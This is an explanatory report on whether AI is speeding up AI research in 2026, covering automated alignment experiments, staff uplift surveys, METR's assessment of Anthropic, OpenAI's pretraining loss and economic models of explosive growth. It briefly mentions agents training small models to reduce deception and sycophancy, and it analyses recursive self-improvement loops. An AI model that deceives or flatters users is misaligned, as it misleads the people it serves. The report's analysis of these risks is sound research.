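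An AI that succeeds at half its tasks is very useful when a researcher is there to catch the failures. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. But without anyone to correct mistakes, even an 80% success rate is low, because a project that needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row would work about 11% of the time.

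### Research with a score to raise

Agents do much better when they can try many things and a score shows which ones worked. The clearest example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models.

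Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received the model's score on three to five tests. The agents could also see what the others had tried. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out.

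People proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The contest favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If each AI method had only a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, 150 attempts would produce at least one winner 95% of the time. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The best methods worked on a test that the agents had never seen, so the gains were real. But the experiment is better evidence that agents can search cheaply and persistently than that they have good ideas, and Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

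Anthropic has seen the same strength elsewhere. It regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers who worked on the problem for about a week closed 23%. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In all these cases, people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

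### Research judgement

Choosing which questions and experiments to pursue is harder to test, because nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out. The available tests give quite different results.

Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but Anthropic had picked these moments because people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the models won about 20% of the time. Nobody knows the true mix, but if both kinds of moment were equally common, a model would win a little over 40% of the time.

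*TasteVal* compares models with 24 human experts on eight set problems, using the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing time on average, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This speed advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. So the models mostly reach good results sooner, without going on to produce much better ones. The problems have quick feedback and a clear score, which most decisions about what to study lack.

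*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models on how well their judgements of AI safety proposals match experts' preferences. This kind of test can cover questions that have no clear score, but the experts could be wrong about which research will succeed.

Models still trail people at planning whole projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers from 2026 with over 90,000 proposals that six models wrote after reading research published up to 2025. The proposals covered about as wide a range of work as the human papers, but rarely included the specific approaches that people later used. Experts rated both without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on chance of success. The experts gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these ideas were weak rather than opportunities people had missed.

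AI judgement therefore seems strongest once someone has chosen the problem and a way to measure success. AI might also catch up with people at choosing problems. One OpenAI researcher said they had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

### How much faster people work

*Uplift* is how much more a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. In the best-known measurement, from early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is weak evidence about uplift today. The developers' mistake is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people to estimate their own uplift.

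In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

According to iXBT, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, a question that is harder to answer casually than the earlier survey's. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to staff, a team that could lose 40% of its people and break even would be getting about 1.7 times as much from each remaining person. The uplift would be smaller if extra staff bring diminishing returns. Even 1.7 is well below the earlier survey's figure of four, though the two surveys are not directly comparable because OpenAI's staff might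 still have had weaker AI tools after losing their best ones.

Self-reports can overstate uplift because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and the METR trial shows how far off those guesses can be. People may also count extra work they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the responsible engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic's poll asked only about projects that staff would have done anyway, but respondents may not have carefully excluded the extra work.

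The amount of code engineers write is also a poor measure of research speed. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even an accurate figure for one person's tasks would not show how much faster the whole company's research goes, because, by Amdahl's law, the slower steps in between limit the overall speedup.

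### Two ways partial automation can stall

Automation can stall, as noted earlier, when the part of a system that AI cannot improve comes to use nearly all of the computing power. Suppose, for example, that a training process generates attempts at practice tasks and then checks them, and that both steps use the same chips. If *A*₁ is the efficiency of checking, *A*₂ the efficiency of generating and *A* the efficiency of the whole, then

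1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

because each fraction is the computing power that a step needs for a given amount of work. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 2, so that *A* is 1. If AI makes generating ten times more efficient, *A*₂ rises to 20 but *A* rises only to 1.82. Another tenfold improvement brings it to 1.98, and it can never pass 2. After the first improvement, checking already uses 91% of the computing power. Progress can resume if AI learns to improve checking too. Doubling *A*₁ would then nearly double the efficiency of the whole process.

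The easy gains can also run out in the part that AI *can* improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. Agents pick faster but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

*s* × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × e^(−*h*)

where *s* is the share within the agents' reach, and *h* and *a* measure how much searching people and agents have done. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

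Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and search five times as fast as people for the same money. The table shows the share of apples picked if a company spends only on agents or only on people.

| Months of spending | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The agents make faster progress than people at first, then stall. A sensible company would run them first and switch to people once few easy improvements were left. A better AI model would let the agents make harder improvements, so progress would speed up again before returning to the pace that people can sustain. In most other models of AI research, by contrast, the acceleration lasts.

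In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to an algorithm that people had already optimised. Running the same agent again would not double the gain.

Two examples support the idea that AI agents were finding shallow improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together improved the program by around 11%. Many were adjustments to numerical settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people contributed a new training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21%. Two changes made with AI help saved about 1% each.

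Agents may quickly become able to solve harder problems, though. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems". He said this before an AI-generated proof resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Agents may improve more slowly in AI research, where results are harder to check, but the shallow improvements of early 2026 are a poor guide to what later models can find.

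Agents could also set off self-improvement in this model, but only if the improvements within their reach raised the next generation's reach by more than the last increase. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out new improvements that human discoveries might make available to agents.

### Lossy self-improvement and the case for trying more ideas

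The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but argues that a runaway loop also requires each improvement to be larger than the last and the process to lose no efficiency as it grows. He expects adding agents and chips to bring more repetition and waste.

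One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, but a model with a better score is not always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

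The August alignment experiments partly address this objection. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, and scored zero overall if any one result did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. In a longer trial, agents worked for a week on two much larger models and reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour together. But people had chosen every measure in advance, and a company training a new flagship model has to decide which abilities matter and how to trade them off.

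AI may not need very good judgement if it can try enough ideas. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an AI's. An AI that tries ten times as many ideas will find as many improvements.

An AI that picks a promising idea a tenth as often as a human researcher will need ten times as many experiments to find one that works. Poor judgement therefore makes a shortage of chips worse. *TasteVal* treats judgement and computing time as interchangeable, so a researcher with half the judgement needs twice the computing time to reach the same result. Someone also has to recognise which idea worked. That is easy when a test gives a reliable score, but otherwise people have to do it. Anthropic has already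 found that code review by its staff has become a bottleneck, and that its employees produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic adds that even if Claude never learns to choose good directions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to AI. It calls the result compounding acceleration, which seems too strong if the human share of the work stays fixed. If choosing directions is 5% of the work, research could become at most 20 times faster, an enormous but one-time gain. The gain would compound only if AI kept taking over more of that 5% or made people better at it.

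### What researchers see as the bottlenecks

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

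One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick out the valuable ones. Two interviewees thought that coming up with ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. A researcher at a leading AI company expected models to reach a point where they could evaluate and rank their own answers. Human time is now "one massive binding constraint", but the researcher expected that to end once models reached that point.

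Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies see new models first, but those who believe in fast progress are also more likely to work there. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each view is among AI researchers.

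The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from 2026. Some interviewees said concrete demonstrations, such as AI training a model on its own, would greatly change their expectations. The agents in the August experiments came close to this: they designed the training methods and ran the training themselves, although people set the goals and built the tests.

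## How much AI has sped up AI progress so far

In autumn 2026, evidence became public on whether AI had sped up progress at three leading AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI published a record of one important measure that showed an even sharper change, but attributed only a small part of it to AI. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. The results are hard to compare, partly because more chips, more staff or a good discovery can also speed up progress.

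### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past results, some assuming steady progress and others acceleration, and compared how well they predicted results not used in the fitting. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress whether people or AI discovered it.

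The next step is to subtract the effects of other inputs. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. Training compute grew fivefold a year in both periods, adding 6 points a year. Better algorithms and data then account for the remaining 4 points a year in the first period and 14 in the second. Compute growth explains none of the acceleration, because it added the same amount in both periods.

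Suppose the research staff also tripled. If λ, the exponent for duplicated work in the Jones model, is 0.6, three times as many people make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The larger staff would then raise the 4 points to about 8, leaving 6 of the extra 10 points unexplained. If nothing else changed, AI accounts for those 6, or 60% of the extra points. If λ is 1, the larger staff would raise the 4 points to 12, and AI's share would fall to 20%. The unexplained points also include the effects of anything nobody measured, such as better data from suppliers or a lucky discovery.

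A controlled experiment would avoid these assumptions, but METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run one that accurately measures how much AI helps researchers. Benchmarks in which agents try to improve training algorithms are also inconclusive. Most lack a good human baseline, and agents may solve the benchmarks' textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at leading companies.

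### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed attempt so far to estimate the speedup. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. They published their conclusions on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

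The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it could see. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

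The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only statistical error. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of its researchers disagreed with one another. METR would not have expected a marked acceleration, because it thought that diminishing returns and the importance of growing compute meant such an acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

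METR's estimate of a 1.9 times speed-up is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had earlier reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few models could shift the estimate this much because there is so little data since the change.

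#### How METR arrived at AI's share

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* describes the 80% figure as a subjective estimate on which the researchers had no consensus, and gives increased hiring as another possible cause. METR used data on staff, compute and algorithms to consider the other inputs, but it reached the 80% figure by judging all the evidence together.

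METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution then grew. Staff said that AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. With the same share, AI would have added about 25% of the old pace at the low end of METR's range and 160% at the high end. So AI's effect could be modest or very large even if the 80% figure is right.

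Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Both figures could be true. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest goes at the same speed, the whole goes about twice as fast.

#### Bottlenecks and missing evidence

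METR looked for limits that might stop further progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It inferred a significant risk that progress would accelerate further, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Chip factories and transmission lines take years to build, so a finding about the next 12 months is little evidence about whether they will limit progress.

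Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the missing parts include the split of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. An outsider would need these parts to redo the subtraction. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

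ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the 80% figure is an expert opinion outsiders can't check.

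### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

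In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. The company's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because scaling laws, the equations that relate loss to the size of a training run, predict a slowdown. In a simple version,

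loss = *E* + *k* / *C*^*a*

where *C* is training compute, *k* and *a* are constants, and *E* is the part of the text that no model could predict. Suppose *E* is 0.5, the loss starts at 1, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the gap between them. The loss falls by 0.10, then by 0.08, then by 0.064. Compute that grows at a steady exponential rate therefore brings smaller and smaller reductions. For loss to fall faster, either compute has to grow much faster or the algorithms and data have to improve.

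Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that OpenAI's models were improving seven times faster. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, neither of which lowers pretraining loss. When the company then returned to improving pretraining, a comparison with those years was bound to show a large acceleration.

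The measurement may also be unreliable. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the record may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later change. The new tokenizer would not explain a fall among models that all use it. OpenAI admits it has little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of OpenAI's method of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

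The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI notes that predicting code was a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Newer models may have an advantage if their training text includes more code like the company's. The value of *E* is also unknown. As loss approaches *E*, small reductions could represent large gains in intelligence, so the same fall in loss may not mean the same progress at different times.

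Comparisons between companies would help, but they are difficult because most companies use different training data and tokenizers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft, however, uses OpenAI's tokenizer and got permission to use OpenAI's test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

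In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and only "in a smaller part to automation", though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence of a self-improvement loop. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which would be a new development rather than a continuation of the acceleration in the graph.

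### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remarks

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

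A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite when he told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* adds that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of model development and considered human oversight essential.

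Something may have changed between the safety report and the interview, since Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives its developers, whether or not it shortens the whole project. For the period up to October, the safety report is better evidence than the interview because it relies on a measured trend.

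AI also writes most of the code at Anthropic, yet METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Anthropic may have better agents or use them better, but its earlier pace may also have been unusually slow.

### Four explanations for the acceleration

The self-improvement loop may already be adding a lot to progress. METR's assessment supports this for Anthropic, and Anthropic staff's descriptions of their work are consistent with it. But AI could have doubled the pace of progress without making it keep rising, just as the neutron count in Fermi's reactor rose and then levelled off while *k* was below 1.

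Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. METR lists this as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than finding new methods. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

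The estimated speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, a score of 150.3 on its index, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of 158.6. That is a rate of about 20 points a year. The earlier rate, up to GPT-5 Pro, was about 11 points a year if measured from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March 2025, but about 7 if measured from OpenAI's o3, released 16 days later. The pace therefore nearly doubled or nearly tripled, depending on the starting model. Both comparisons suggest that progress also sped up outside Anthropic, so Anthropic catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But five months is a short period, and each score has an error of a few points.

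The gains may also be concentrated in tasks that a computer can check, which are the easiest tasks for companies to train models on. The AECI focuses on such tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which is driven more by mathematics at the high end. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) about METR's time horizons, which are also based on easily verified tasks.

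Lee also shows how noisy the measurements can be. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Naam finds that the 80% time horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, and METR has seen signs that the AECI sometimes *understates* growth in real-world effects. AI is therefore getting better at messy work, but it is much less certain that progress is accelerating there than on benchmarks.

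Coding agents may have brought a one-time gain, limited by the steps they do not speed up. Reasoning models may have caused a similar jump when companies first trained them, because reinforcement learning used little compute at first and could grow much faster than the total supply of chips. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and little change in pace otherwise, but the unreleased models no longer fit that pattern. Google DeepMind's steady trend suggests that coding agents do not automatically bring a large jump.

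All four explanations could be partly right. It seems likely that AI has made Anthropic's research noticeably faster, because people with access to the internal data reached that conclusion after considering the main alternatives. The evidence for a doubling across the whole field is much weaker, and one year of data is too little to tell whether the new pace will hold steady or keep rising. The four explanations imply different results for 2027.

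| Explanation | Pace of Anthropic's index in 2027 | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining loop | Keeps rising above twice the old rate | The rise continues without faster growth in staff or compute, and other companies speed up as they automate more research |
| Unusually slow baseline | Falls towards the usual pace of leading models, or stays level | Other companies show little change from their own long-run trends |
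| Gains mostly in easily checked tasks | Stays high or rises | Success at messy research tasks improves much more slowly |
| One-time step from coding agents | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls as ideas get harder to find | Better coding agents no longer shorten research projects |

AI progress could slow in 2027 even if the loop has not weakened. Scripps News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. If they do, their capability scores will rise more slowly, however much AI could have sped up the work. To tell whether the loop had weakened, researchers would then need to know how much staff time and compute the companies had held back.

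## How economists have assessed the speed claims

A year of data cannot show whether AI progress will keep accelerating, so economists have tried to work out what continued acceleration would require. They ask whether AI will improve itself faster and faster, and whether growth in the whole economy will accelerate as a result. Some of their apparent disagreements arise because they are answering different questions.

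### When automated research makes growth explode

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply Charles Jones's model of research to an economy in which machines gradually take over research tasks. They assume that research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the effect on growth depends on how far automation goes.

| Research tasks that machines take over | Effect on growth |
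|---|---|
| A fixed share, once | A one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate |
| A constant share of the remaining tasks every year | Faster growth, but at a steady rate |
| All of them | Growth that keeps accelerating, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly |

In the middle case, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, about half are left after 14 years, so each can have twice as many researchers without any new hiring. This has the same effect as adding researchers every year, so the growth rate is permanently higher but does not keep rising.

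With full automation, growth can become infinite in finite time, but that may take very long. Suppose technology improves by 2% in the first year, and each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41%. In a simplified version of the model, growth reaches 4% a year after 50 years and 20% after 90, and becomes infinite after 100. If each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7%, growth becomes infinite after about 500 years. Economists who call growth "explosive" are describing the shape of the curve, which can include decades of ordinary growth.

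Explosive growth requires full automation only because of the assumption about substitution between tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. In one of the paper's examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and growth still explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%.

Aghion and colleagues also give reasons why growth might not explode even with full automation. Good ideas may run out for machines as they do for people. They write that AI might be a better fisherman, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". Faster innovation could also discourage investment in research. If each invention needs some human work, and AI makes the next invention arrive almost at once, nobody has time to profit from that work before it is obsolete. This objection matters less for AI companies if AI can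 do that work too.

### Signs of acceleration in economic data

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that such an acceleration had already begun. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) considers an economy that uses labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If information capital keeps improving and can easily replace labour, it gradually takes over production and growth accelerates. In one simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth does not change dramatically for decades, but it becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

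Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model and checked them against US data.

| Predicted sign | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods getting cheaper at a growing rate | Prices relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year afterwards | No |
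| Rapidly rising capital per unit of output | Fell slowly | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rose slowly | Yes |
| Faster wage growth | No acceleration | No |

Even the two positive results suggested that acceleration was many decades away. In the simulation, acceleration becomes obvious once capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital.

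These tests are better at showing whether the economy has already changed than at giving early warning. The data end by 2014, before modern language models. Information-processing equipment and software made up only about 5% of US private capital in 2012, so even very rapid progress in them would have been hard to see in national totals. An AI company could go through several rounds of accelerating self-improvement before any of the six signs appeared.

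In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson used a much longer history to reach a more dramatic forecast. He divides history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The hunter-gatherer economy took over 200,000 years to double. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human workers. His blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions, but Hanson's argument doesn't depend on that model.

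The pattern shows that the growth rate can change, even though it has been steady in rich countries for two centuries. But the rate has jumped only twice, and the pattern doesn't explain why a third jump should be similar in size. A forecast based on this pattern is also about economic output, so it doesn't directly estimate how fast AI would improve.

### Loops that are too weak alone

The models described so far have one research sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include many sectors, and progress in each can help research in the others. For example, better chips let AI companies run more experiments, and better AI software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

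As a made-up example, suppose there are two sectors, software and chips. Improving software by 1% makes software research produce 0.7% more improvement a year and chip research 0.4% more. Improving chips by 1% makes chip research produce 0.7% more improvement a year and software research 0.4% more.

If chips stay the same, software research produces only 0.7% more for each 1% that software improves. The yearly gains grow more slowly than the software, so its percentage growth rate falls. Chip growth would slow in the same way if software stayed the same. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, research in each sector produces 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1% more. The yearly gains then grow faster than the technology, and both growth rates rise.

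When each of two sectors has a loop below 1 by itself, growth accelerates if the product of the cross effects is larger than the product of the shortfalls, the amounts by which the loops fall below 1. Here the cross effects give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the shortfalls 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so growth accelerates. If better chips raised the output of software research by only 0.1%, the first product would be 0.04 and growth would slow, even with the effect in the other direction still at 0.4.

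Burtsev shows that every AI company could be below the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if the industry is above it, because an advance at one company can speed up research at another. A measurement at a single company could therefore underestimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into research across the industry.

Combining loops makes acceleration more likely, but it doesn't make the slower loops faster. In the example, software depends on chips to get above the threshold, and new chips take months or years to arrive. Software companies' progress might slow between chip generations even though the combined system was accelerating over a decade.

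### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to measure the loop. They leave out the slower loops through chips and the wider economy, and calculate whether AI's help with algorithms is enough by itself. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

is greater than 1.

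They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get 6.5, which means doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Each additional point on the index must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

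At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would double research effort. With a return of 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than its predecessor, so to match that rate, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points below Opus 4.8, came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 came entirely from those 16 points, research effort grew by about 9% per point, doubling about every eight points. It needed to double every 4.5 points. Multiplying the unrounded growth figure, 0.087, by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

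#### How the result depends on the inputs

The effect of efficiency on capability is the best measured of the three factors, though the estimate relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute. The return to research is less certain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The estimate of how capability affects research effort is close to a guess. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high.

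The table changes one assumption at a time, using other estimates that they cite.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
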